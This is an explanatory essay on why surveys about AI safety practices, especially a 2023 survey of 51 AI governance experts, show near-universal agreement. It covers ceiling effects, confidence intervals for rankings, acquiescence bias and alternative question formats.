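# Why surveys on AI safety practices find near-universal agreement, and how to ask about tradeoffs

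## What these surveys ask and what they report

Surveys on AI safety often list practices that AI developers might adopt, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release or reporting accidents to a government, and ask respondents whether developers should adopt each one. The respondents may be specialists or members of the public, and in both groups nearly everyone usually supports nearly every practice.

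Endorsement survey is a convenient name for a questionnaire of this type, one that asks whether AI developers should adopt each of a list of safety practices. A form with fifty practices on it and an agree-or-disagree scale under each is an example. The questions are usually Likert items. A Likert item is a statement that respondents answer on an ordered scale, here from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One that 51 experts answered in 2023 reads "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and AGI labs are the companies trying to build it.)

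Of the 51 experts, 43 strongly agreed with that statement, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed. There are two common ways to boil such answers down. The agreement share is the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree, here 50 out of 51, or 98%. Mean agreement is the average answer when the five options score -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, from "strongly disagree" up to "strongly agree":

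(43 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 1 × (-1)) / 51 = 92 / 51 ≈ 1.80

A mean of 1.80 is close to the scale's maximum of 2. When answers bunch at the top of a scale, they form a ceiling, which hides any differences above that point. Agreement among the same experts was also 98% for external red teaming, in which a lab hires outsiders to attack its model or provoke it into harmful behaviour. The two figures don't show which practice the experts would keep if they could keep only one.

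A tradeoff is a choice in which more of one good thing means less of another. The standard example in AI is that more testing means a later release. The statement about audits includes no tradeoff because it mentions neither a delay nor a financial cost.

### The 2023 survey

The statement comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). All seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and ran the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They wrote that best practices for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had "not yet emerged". For instance, they could find no public sign that any of these labs had a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

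The researchers invited 92 experts, and 51 replied (55.4%). They selected people for their publications and positions, and for their likely availability and willingness to take part, a method called purposive sampling. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at an AGI lab. Thirty-three chose to be named, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eleven people from Google DeepMind. The researchers acknowledged that their invitations probably favored people they already knew of, and that the experts who replied may differ from those who did not.

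Most of the 50 statements begin "AGI labs should", and the rest also recommend what labs should do. The statements came from what individual labs already did or had announced they would do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with colleagues. Respondents answered on the five-point scale or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and twenty optional, so each statement received between 36 and 51 answers. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the whole form, including the definitions. That leaves roughly 15 seconds per rating, enough for a first reaction but not for much deliberation.

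For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should follow it. Mean agreement across all practices was 1.39, a little under halfway from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree", and no practice had a negative mean. The labs' own staff, if anything, agreed most strongly. Of the 2,285 ratings, including "I don't know" answers, 103 (4.5%) expressed disagreement.

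For each of seven practices, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed. These were third-party audits, red teaming, risk assessment before deployment, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, safety restrictions on model use, monitoring of deployed systems, and internal review of research before publication. Only one practice, notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, lacked majority agreement, and even there more people agreed (16) than disagreed (5).

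The counts for six of the practices give an idea of the range:

| Practice | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know | Agreement share | Mean agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.90 |
| Third-party model audits | 43 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Internal review before publication | 38 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 98.0% | 1.69 |
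| Enterprise risk management | 14 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 56.9% | 1.00 |
| Avoid capabilities jumps | 8 | 13 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 56.8% | 0.64 |
| Notify other labs | 4 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 42.1% | 0.44 |

Schuett and colleagues counted "I don't know" answers in the total when they calculated the agreement share, but left them out of the mean. A low agreement share can therefore come from people who object to a practice or from people who have never heard of it, and the share alone doesn't show which. In the fourth and fifth rows, enterprise risk management (running the whole company under a formal risk framework) and avoiding capabilities jumps (not deploying models much more capable than any that exist) have almost the same agreement share. But 13 of the 51 respondents had no answer on enterprise risk management, and the researchers suspected that many did not know the frameworks the statement gave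 as examples. Without those 13, the share rises to 29 out of 38, or 76%. The same correction raises the share for avoiding capabilities jumps only to 21 out of 33, or 64%, and some respondents did oppose that practice.

### The same pattern in other surveys

Other surveys have also found lopsided agreement, among both experts and the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of US adults, found that 89% supported compulsory disclosure of safety-test results and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

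Experts do not agree with every statement, however. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts, using the same five-point scale as the 2023 survey, which had the same lead author. A threshold here is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer has to take extra precautions. As one would expect, experts agreed with statements about the good qualities of thresholds, and "thresholds should be verifiable by external actors" had the highest mean of all, at 1.56. On average, they disagreed with leaving the choice of thresholds solely to AI companies (-1.43) or solely to governments (-0.42), but agreed with giving it to panels of various stakeholders (1.08). They also disagreed, on average, with using a single threshold for the computing power used in training (-0.53).

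The statements about who should set thresholds are competing answers to one question. A respondent who wants a panel to set them has reason to reject the statement that companies should decide alone. Hardly any of the 2023 statements conflict in this way. A lab can commission an audit, hire a red team and appoint a chief risk officer, so a respondent can easily agree with all three. The five-point scale can therefore register disagreement among experts, and the near-unanimity of 2023 must owe a good deal to the content of the statements.

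### From agreement to priorities

Schuett and colleagues pictured governance as a sequence in which companies try out different arrangements, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and governments eventually write the standards into law. They meant their survey mainly to help best practices emerge. Labs could compare their own conduct with the list to find gaps. Standards bodies and the European officials then negotiating the EU's AI Act could also draw on it. In the United States, regulators and legislators could use the findings "to prioritize different policy interventions". Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues repeated this advice that June in *New Survey*, a summary on the Centre's website.

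Using the survey to find gaps in a lab's practices seems reasonable. A lab with no emergency response plan learns that 49 of 51 experts think it should have one, and it can start writing the plan without knowing how it compares with the 49 other practices. The paper refers to this sort of use when it calls the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug", because the agreement identifies practices with broad support and others can then work out the details.

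Setting priorities is harder. A regulator with the staff to write and enforce three new rules next year would have to choose among seven practices that all have 98% agreement. Their mean scores range from 1.90 for risk assessment before deployment to 1.69 for internal review of research, but most of that gap comes from nine people who chose "strongly" for the first and not the second, which is a weak reason to prefer one rule over the other.

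Even with a larger sample, agreement scores would not show which practices matter most. A respondent who strongly agrees is confident that labs should do something, but that something can be small and cheap. In the 2023 survey, having a plan for security incidents such as cyberattacks scored 1.74, while pausing the development of a model that turns out to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.61. The plan probably scored higher because it is uncontroversial, while the pause is expensive and made a few more people hesitate, rather than because the experts thought the plan more important. To rank the two, a regulator would need to know how much risk each removes and what each costs, which agreement scores don't measure.

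The ratings still help with choosing between practices at the top of the list and those at the bottom. A regulator considering whether to require labs to notify one another before each release, for example, would learn that the idea had lukewarm support. The ratings are less useful for choosing among the practices that nearly everyone endorsed, which are the candidates to put in place first.

### Why the agreement might be so high

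Some of the agreement may be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some may come from the wording, since it is hard to oppose "appropriate" safety restrictions or "adequate" measures against espionage. Some may also arise because a respondent could agree to all 50 practices without giving anything up.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract framing of their survey had raised agreement, and that exact instructions for carrying out each practice would have lowered it. They also did not specify when labs should adopt the practices, so one respondent may have assumed "now" and another "as we approach AGI". They did not ask respondents for their reasons.

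A later review discussed the tradeoffs missing from the survey. In 2025, two evaluators assessed the survey for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research papers. Both rated it highly, according to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025), which also disclosed a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. But in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the anonymous evaluator warned against reading abstract agreement as a guide to what would happen in practice. The evaluator thought the items mostly captured "agreement in principle", and wondered whether support for red teaming and outside audits would hold up "if they significantly delayed product releases".

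The survey does not answer that question, and the evaluator did not claim to know the answer. The published figures would fit equally well whether 98% of these experts or only half would accept a six-month delay for an audit.

Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, collected the evaluators' other doubts. The sample may have included too many people who already cared a great deal about safety. Another concern was circularity, because some of the statements described what labs were already doing, and people from the labs then agreed with them. They also reported an objection to the paper's claim that its findings suggest labs need to improve their risk management, because it was difficult to see how the results supported this. That objection seems right about the ratings, which record what experts think labs should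 do. The claim also depends on what labs actually did, and for this the paper relied on public information.

The experts in the 2023 study were well aware that safety practices involve tradeoffs. At an online workshop on 5 May, while the survey was still open, the authors asked the 21 attendees what stood in the way of best practices. One answer was that labs might give up profit for safety only if the other labs did the same. Another was that labs have an incentive to race, reasoning that a less responsible company would otherwise get there first. In the survey's box for missing practices, several respondents wrote about balancing profit against benefit to society, which none of the 50 statements had required them to do.

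## How to recognise a ceiling and what it hides

A reader can usually spot a ceiling from the tables in a survey's appendix, starting with the share of respondents who chose the highest option. In the 2023 survey, 47 of 51 experts (92%) strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, and for 28 of the 50 practices, more than half of respondents strongly agreed.

Health researchers often find ceilings when they ask patients about their care, and they use rules of thumb to identify them. *Long-Term Conditions Questionnaire (LTCQ)*, a study of a questionnaire for patients and social care users in England, counted a ceiling on a question when more than 40% of respondents chose the most positive answer and fewer than 5% the most negative. By that rule, 38 of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey have a ceiling. But the rule is only a convention. Ayasse and Bocell, in *Does Our Instrument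 Include the Right Response Options?*, simulated 500 respondents and found that the damage depended on the number of answer options and the number of skewed questions, as well as the share of respondents in the top category.

A ceiling harms some uses of a survey more than others. The LTCQ researchers found ceilings on five of their questions but did not see them as a problem in themselves, because a clinic would use the questionnaire to find the few patients who gave negative answers. Someone can similarly read an endorsement survey to look for objections. A ceiling is more of a problem for a reader who wants to rank the top practices.

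A second sign is a small spread of answers. For 11 of the 50 practices, the first and third quartiles are both 2, so about three quarters or more of those who gave a rating chose "strongly agree". The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.13 for risk assessment before deployment and 1.36 for avoiding capabilities jumps. The 0.13 is low partly because answers that average 1.90 on a scale that stops at 2 cannot have a variance much above 0.4, whatever the respondents think. It doesn't by itself show deep consensus, since two experts could both choose "strongly agree" even if one thinks a risk assessment does ten times as much good as the other thinks.

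### How much the order at the top is worth

Suppose the 51 experts were a random draw from a larger body of similar experts. If 50 of the 51 agreed with a practice, what share of the larger body would agree? The usual formula, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 94% to 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval copes better with shares close to 0% or 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

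Here p is the share in the sample (50/51 = 0.980), n is the number of respondents (51), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. That gives

(0.980 + 0.038 ± 0.054) / 1.075 ≈ 0.947 ± 0.050

or about 90% to 99.7%. For pausing the development of dangerous models, which 47 of 51 endorsed, the interval is 81% to 97%, so the two overlap a good deal. For notifying other labs (16 of 38) it is 28% to 58%, far below both. The survey therefore separates the top of the list from the bottom, but not one leading practice from another.

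The interval also leaves out the 41 invited experts who never replied, because it covers only sampling error. If all of them had disagreed, which is very unlikely, a practice with 50 supporters would have had 54% agreement among the 92 invited.

The means look more informative than the shares because they reflect the difference between "somewhat" and "strongly". Risk assessment before deployment scored 1.90 and third-party audits 1.80, with 95% intervals of roughly 1.80 to 2.00 and 1.66 to 1.94. These intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't prove that the scores are equal. A difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap somewhat, according to Statistics By Jim, a statistics website. It is safer to examine the difference itself, as *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024), a US Census Bureau paper, does for whole rankings.

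The published counts are enough to test whether risk assessment is more popular than audits. The same 51 people rated both, and their scores add up to 97 for risk assessment and 92 for audits. In the case most favourable to risk assessment, everyone who rated the two differently preferred it. Each of these people adds at least one point to the gap, so there can be at most five of them. If the practices were equally popular and each person's preference were random, all five would lean the same way one time in sixteen. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so the difference isn't significant even in this case.

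Some practices' places on the list depend on a single answer. Safety restrictions and red teaming each received 42 "strongly agree" and 8 "somewhat agree" answers. The one remaining answer was neutral for safety restrictions, which scored 1.80, and "strongly disagree" for red teaming, which scored 1.76.

Other places in the ranking depend on how answers are scored. Risk assessment before training and having an emergency response plan tie at 1.65 when a strong answer counts twice as much as a mild one. Risk assessment leads if strong answers count three times as much, and the emergency plan leads if they count one and a half times as much. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) discusses the general problem that nobody knows how the points on a Likert scale correspond to the feelings behind them. It cites an earlier demonstration that rescaling the options without changing their order can reverse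 virtually any finding from such scales.

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) proposes measuring the doubt about a whole ranking as the proportion of possible orderings that the intervals fail to rule out. The intervals for the seven practices with 98% agreement all overlap one another, so they rule out none of the 5,040 (7!) possible orderings. This somewhat overstates the doubt. The gap between the first and last of the seven (1.90 against 1.69) is on the edge of significance when taken alone, and a test of differences might exclude some orderings.

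A ceiling in a survey makes the leading places less certain than they can be in other rankings. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for this kind of analysis, uses the 2018 maths scores of OECD countries as an example. The United Kingdom came 13th, with a plausible range from 7th to 23rd, but the places of the countries at the top and bottom were less uncertain.

### Why very different practices get the same answer

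A larger sample would narrow the intervals, but it still wouldn't rank the practices by their value. A simple model explains why. Suppose a respondent estimates the benefit of a practice (b), subtracts its cost (c), and agrees if the remainder is above some threshold (t):

agree if b − c > t

With a threshold of zero, the respondent agrees with anything that does even slightly more good than harm, so practices with net benefits of 1 and 50 both get a yes. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a mathematical paper on collective decisions, uses a similar rule to define the share of voters whose preference exceeds a given strength. An agreement share is likewise the proportion of people above one cut-off, and it doesn't measure how far above it they are.

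Respondents also differ in their estimates. In the invented example below, the estimates for each practice follow a bell curve, and respondents disagree more about the more ambitious ones.

| Practice | Average net benefit | Standard deviation | Agree, threshold 0 | Agree, threshold 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident response plan | 1 | 0.4 | 99% | 0% |
| Outside audit | 5 | 2.5 | 98% | 2% |
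| Staged release | 20 | 10 | 98% | 84% |
| Pause if dangerous | 50 | 30 | 95% | 91% |

Each percentage is the share of the bell curve above the threshold. For the pause, zero lies 50/30 = 1.67 standard deviations below the average, and 95% of a bell curve lies above that point.

At a threshold of zero, the most valuable practice has the lowest agreement share. The share depends on the average divided by the standard deviation, so a small benefit that nobody disputes gets a higher share than a large one that some people doubt. This reversal depends on the standard deviations chosen here. If they were all equal, the shares would follow the order of the values, although every practice with an average more than three standard deviations above the threshold would round to 100%. At a threshold of 10, which corresponds to a question where answering yes means giving something up, the shares do follow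 the order of the values.

Kaiser and Wilson (2019) made a similar comparison in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*. They argued that what people do depends on how strong their attitude is relative to how hard it is to act on. Someone who cares a little about the environment may recycle cardboard, but giving up meat takes a stronger commitment. Marking a box on a survey is among the easiest things to do. This difficulty falls on the respondent, whereas c in the model above can include costs to labs or the public, but in both cases a yes that demands little can't separate strong supporters from mild ones.

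Answers that take little effort to give can still be informative. Kaiser and Wilson reanalysed a survey from the 1984 US presidential election, in which voters had given 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. With these answers, the probability of correctly telling a Reagan voter from a Mondale voter rose from 58% to 88%. But the prediction relied on differences between voters' answers, and there are almost no differences to use when 98% of respondents give the same answer.

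### Why a longer scale helps only in part

Offering more response options helps only partly. In the model, it adds cut-offs above the first one. Suppose that on a seven-point scale "somewhat agree" begins at a net benefit of 0, "agree" at 2 and "strongly agree" at 4. The share choosing "strongly agree" would then be 0% for the incident plan, 66% for the audit, 95% for staged release and 94% for the pause. We could now identify the two least valuable practices, but we still couldn't distinguish staged release from a pause worth two and a half times as much, because most estimates for both lie above the last cut-off. An eleven-point scale might move that cut-off higher, but its top option would still have no upper limit.

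Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues (2014), in *Designing questionnaires*, compared short and long scales among 2,400 patients of a Swiss hospital. Each patient answered the same five questions twice, once with three or four labelled options and once on a scale from 0 to 10. On the longer scale, the share giving the best possible answer fell from 73% to 67% for willingness to return to the hospital, from 90% to 69% for being treated with respect, and from 80% to 48% for the answers patients got from nurses. The researchers concluded that the longer scale had not substantially reduced the ceiling, and suggested asking about concrete situations instead. Their conclusion seems a little harsh given the result for nurses, although that question had only three labelled options on the short scale. The question about nurses also went from the second-highest share of top ratings on the short scale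 to the lowest on the long one.

Extra options can also add noise, because people struggle to tell neighbouring points apart. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated scales with 2 to 100 options. The gains from adding options levelled off between 5 and 10. When the researchers assumed that errors grow with the number of options, the best number was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how fast the errors grew. They spaced the cut-offs evenly across the range of opinion, so their simulated questions had no ceiling.

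Survey designers can instead put more options at the positive end, as *Evidence‐Based Survey Design* (2020) recommends. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that people who survey users of online platforms found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 out of 5 when the bar was low, for example when they asked whether a post was "worth your time". A YouTube survey used the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A scale like this would probably spread out the answers on AI safety practices too, but a regulator still couldn't convert "extremely good" into weeks of delay or millions of dollars.

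The number of items that count as agreed depends on the rating scale and the threshold for consensus. Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021), in *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, randomly gave people either a 5-point or a 9-point scale for rating which outcomes matter most in research on pelvic girdle pain. After three rounds, about twice as many outcomes had reached consensus on the 5-point scale. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, raising the required agreement from 60% to 90% cut the number of agreed treatment goals on a five-point scale from 15 to none. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 49 practices count as agreed if the threshold is a simple majority, 20 if it is 90%, and 14 if it is 95%.

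### What a ceiling establishes

A ceiling is good evidence that few of the people asked oppose a practice in principle. When one expert in 51 disagrees, the Wilson interval for the share of opponents among similar experts runs from 0.3% to 10%. When nobody disagrees, as with risk assessment before deployment, the upper limit is still 7%. A committee drafting a standard can reasonably include such practices without a long argument. It should be more careful about assuming that other kinds of experts would agree. Schuett and colleagues suggested that future surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power, and their own results don't show how those people would answer.

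A ceiling is not evidence of priority, though readers often treat it as such. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) tested a survey method that measures how much weight respondents give to one question relative to another, which standard surveys don't show. Left-wing voters put more weight on one of two questions than centrists did, though their preferred answers did not differ significantly. Experts who all agree that labs should commission audits and have emergency plans may likewise disagree about which matters more.

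Nor does the ceiling in the 2023 survey show urgency, since the statements left the timing open.

Whether respondents would accept the tradeoffs of a practice is a further question, and the 2023 survey offers only weak evidence on it. Lab employees, whose companies would bear much of the burden, agreed most strongly overall. But their mean agreement was lower than everyone else's for pausing the development of dangerous models (1.36 against 1.91) and for notifying a government before deployment (0.55 against 1.23). Differences between sectors were not significant for any single practice, so these gaps may be chance. If they are real, some lab employees were already thinking about drawbacks that the statements did not mention.

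## How much of the agreement is a habit of agreeing

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may have raised agreement in the 2023 survey, but it probably explains little of the near-unanimity on the statements with the most support. Studies of the public find that it can add from a few to more than twenty percentage points to a statement's support, but it usually adds least where nearly everyone would agree anyway.

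### Why people agree by habit

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) lists three explanations for why people tend to agree with survey statements, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are agreeable by temperament and say yes to avoid friction. Others take the statement for the researcher's own opinion and defer to someone they think knows better. Still others agree to save effort, since people who check a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true, and a respondent in a hurry may stop after finding one.

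Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, showed how readily people say yes to a suggestion. They analysed interviews with 67 people about how they had understood the questions in a draft health survey. The interviewer suggested an unlikely reading of each question to 41 of them and asked whether they had had it in mind, but asked the other 26 openly what they had been thinking of. The first group affirmed the unlikely readings over five times as often as the second group volunteered them. Part of that gap must exist because it is easier to recognise an idea than to think of it. Conrad and colleagues also note that acquiescence appears mainly in surveys where an interviewer asks the questions, and more often among people with less education.

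### Testing with reversed statements

To measure acquiescence, researchers can give half of the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. In one experiment by Saris and colleagues, some people rated the claim that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and others rated the claim that doctors rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with the first claim should match the share disagreeing with the second.

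Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, compared original and reversed wordings of 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories, in six surveys in the United States and China. Measured belief was higher with the original wording for 52 of the 53. For example, 64% of respondents agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not.

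One of their questions, like those in the AI survey, asks what somebody should do. In the original wording, 80% of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose. In the reversed wording, only 52% disagreed that candidates "need not" accept it. Some of this 28-point gap may have other causes, since "need not" isn't the exact opposite of "should" and people make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement. But awkward negations don't seem to explain the general pattern, because the average bias was slightly larger for the 35 questions with an unambiguous negation (8.9 points) than for the others (7.3).

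Careless or dishonest respondents seem to have caused much of the bias. In 2020, Hill and Roberts asked an online panel about the 2016 election, and the original wording raised belief by 14.7 points on average. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated the experiment in August 2025 and found a gap of 11.7 points on the same platform but only 4.9 points on a better panel. Attention checks did not fully solve the problem, since the platform's odd results persisted even among people who passed them all.

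Cruz and colleagues also overturned Hill and Roberts's finding that less educated people acquiesce more. That result depended on 14 respondents whose education the data file recorded as -3105. Without them, people who said they had a postgraduate degree acquiesced the most, which would be a problem for surveys that rely on experts to answer carefully. But education made no difference on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues concluded that the original platform had attracted people who lied about their degrees and paid little attention to the questions.

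*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found that the size of the bias also varied with the sample and the attitude being measured, such as populism or sexism. In some of its 160 tests, acquiescence reversed the direction of the relationship between two attitudes. So we can't apply a single figure from surveys of the public to a survey of AI experts.

### Questions without the word "agree"

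Another approach is to replace agree/disagree options with ones that name what the researcher wants to measure, which makes the question "item-specific". A question about audits could be "How important is it that labs commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models?", with options from "not at all important" to "extremely important". This removes the option to simply agree, though respondents can still answer carelessly.

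Item-specific questions should also be easier to answer. *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019) describes someone who reads that medical researchers work "very hard" to keep participants safe, but who thinks the researchers work pretty hard. On an agreement scale, this person has to judge how far "pretty hard" falls short of "very hard", and then whether the difference amounts to disagreement. If the options run from "not at all hard" to "extremely hard", they only have to pick the closest one.

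Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people across Europe. Respondents answered the same three questions twice, about an hour apart, usually in different formats. The researchers used the correlations between the answers to estimate each question's quality, the share of the variation in answers (from 0 to 1) that reflects real differences of opinion. The rest comes from random error and people's personal habits in using a scale.

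| Subject | Countries | Quality of the three item-specific questions | Quality with an agreement or truth scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.21, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.37 |
| Respondent's own job | 10 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.58, 0.60 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.48, 0.51, 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76, 0.81, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.45, 0.47 |

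The item-specific version did better than the agreement scale on every question except whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, which respondents probably had no way of knowing. When the agreement scale had eleven options instead of five, its quality on the effects of immigration fell to between 0.21 and 0.32.

These differences are large, but the questions sometimes differed in more than format. In the third experiment, the item-specific questions were about how many immigrants the country should allow in, while the agreement version was about whether it should allow more. Someone content with the present number could answer "many" to one and "disagree" to the other. Saris and colleagues also could not tell how much of the loss in quality came from acquiescence. Some may have come from people reading "strongly agree" in different ways, such as "I am very sure" or "very much so".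 And the quality scores do not show how many more people say yes because of an agreement scale, which is what a reader of the AI survey would want to know.

Lelkes and Weiss (2015), however, found that item-specific questions about political efficacy, the feeling that one can influence politics, were no more reliable or valid than agree-disagree ones, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Their paper, *Much ado about acquiescence*, compared the two formats using two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study. They concluded that either the agree-disagree format had not made the answers worse or the item-specific format had not corrected the problem.

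In their 2019 study, Dykema and her co-authors randomly assigned 64 people to answer either agreement-scale or item-specific questions. The agreement scale was more reliable, but neither format was more valid. The higher reliability may not be an advantage, because a habit of agreeing can also make someone's answers more consistent. The item-specific questions seemed to make people think harder, but for some questions, people answering in that format were more likely to favour the last options.

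Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) still recommended item-specific questions for most purposes in a later review of the research, *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*. That seems reasonable for a new survey, where the change takes little more than writing separate answer options. It may also lower some scores. In an experiment with 1,002 returned mail surveys, described in *Tipping scales* (Schrage, 2021), half the respondents rated how well statements such as "I consider myself a leader" described them. For half of the positive questions, their average scores were lower than those on an agreement scale. But experts who choose "strongly agree" for audits could just as easily choose "extremely important", so changing the format alone may not stop scores from clustering at the top of the scale.

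### What acquiescence adds to a high score

Suppose a share *a* of respondents agrees with anything, and a share *p* of everyone else supports the practice. If the habitual agreers' real opinions are like everyone else's, *p* is also the true level of support. The share who agree with the statement (*F*) is then

F = a + (1 − a)p

The habitual agreers also agree with the reversed statement, along with everyone else who opposes the practice. The share who agree with that version is

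R = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

When we add the two, *p* cancels out and F + R = 1 + a. This gives a simple way to estimate both unknowns from a survey that asks both versions:

a = F + R − 1

p = (F − a) / (1 − a)

Schrage mentions research suggesting that roughly 10% of respondents are yea-sayers. If 10% of the experts in the 2023 survey would agree with any statement, 98% agreement would mean true support of (0.98 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 97.8%, and the average agreement of 85.2% would fall to 83.6%. The table also gives the results for 5%, close to the gap on the better panel, and for 28%, the gap on the question about accepting election results.

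| Observed agreement | True support if 5% agree with anything | If 10% do | If 28% do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% (the seven leading practices) | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| 85.2% (average practice) | 84.4% | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| 42.1% (notifying other labs) | 39.1% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The correction barely changes the highest scores because habitual agreers inflate a score only when they don't actually agree, and on these items almost everyone does. True support of 50% would appear as 98% only if 96% of the experts agreed with any statement put to them. The correction is also small for "strongly agree" answers. If the 10% who agree habitually always chose "strongly agree", correcting for them would lower the share choosing it for risk assessment before deployment from 92% to 91%. Under this model, then, acquiescence cannot explain the near-universal agreement.

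Support for third-party audits would remain high even if the 10% figure were far too low. Only 29 of the 51 experts agreed that labs should adopt enterprise risk management, so at most 29 can have agreed with everything. Excluding all 29 would leave 22 experts, of whom 21 (95%) supported third-party audits.

### When only the undecided drift

The model assumes that people who agree by habit have the same opinions as everyone else, but they may be the people who have no opinion. Someone who has thought hard about audits and opposes them will probably say so, while someone who has never considered them may choose "agree" because the statement sounds sensible.

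Suppose that 70% of respondents really support a practice, 2% oppose it and 28% are undecided. The survey records 98% agreement if all the undecided respondents agree out of habit, and 84% if half of them do. The effect is far larger than before because the habitual agreement now comes only from people who don't already support the practice.

Asking respondents about a reversed statement would expose a problem with the answers, but wouldn't establish the true level of support. If 70% support the practice, 2% oppose it, and the 28% who are undecided agree with whichever version they see, 98% would agree with the original and 30% with its reverse. From these answers, the formula gives a = 0.28 and true support of 97.2%. Hill and Roberts's correction instead assumes that acquiescence shifts measured support by equal amounts in opposite directions on the two versions. It takes the midpoint between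 the 98% who agree with the original and the 70% who disagree with the reverse, which is 84%. The same answers are compatible with 70%, 84% and 97.2%, and choosing between these figures requires some idea of how many respondents were undecided.

The 2023 survey allows a rough estimate. On enterprise risk management, 29 of the 51 experts agreed and 19 chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know". Even if all 29 were undecided and agreed out of habit, that would be 29 of 48 undecided experts, or 60%. On third-party audits, 50 experts agreed and nobody chose either of those two options. If six of the 50 had been undecided, and each had a 60% chance of agreeing anyway, the chance that all six would agree is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. This suggests that at most five supporters were undecided, and that true support was at least 45 out of 51 (88%).

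The 88% is only a rough lower bound, because experts may agree out of habit more readily about audits, which sound familiar, than about a management framework they have never heard of. Offering a "not sure" option does not always help. On the better of the two panels that Cruz and his co-authors used, the wording of the statement affected answers most when respondents had that option.

### What carries over to experts

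All of the experiments above tested members of the public, and the usual reasons for acquiescence don't all apply equally to experts. The 2023 respondents answered anonymously online, with no interviewer to please. Many were at least as senior as the researchers, so they had little reason to defer to them. Some goodwill towards the project may have influenced them, since the researchers invited people they knew of and one of the named respondents worked at the same centre. But much of the bias in Hill and Roberts's data seems to come from paid respondents who rush through online panels, and there is no obvious equivalent among experts invited by name.

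Saving effort is the more plausible cause. An expert who finishes the form in the median time of 11 minutes has to answer quickly, and agreeing with a familiar proposal is quick. Nothing in the form interrupts a run of agreement either, because nearly all the statements favor more precaution or more openness to scrutiny. Even the negative ones are about avoiding something risky, such as open-sourcing powerful models without showing that it is safe. An expert who had stopped reading and kept agreeing would therefore give much the same answers as one who sincerely wanted labs to be more careful.

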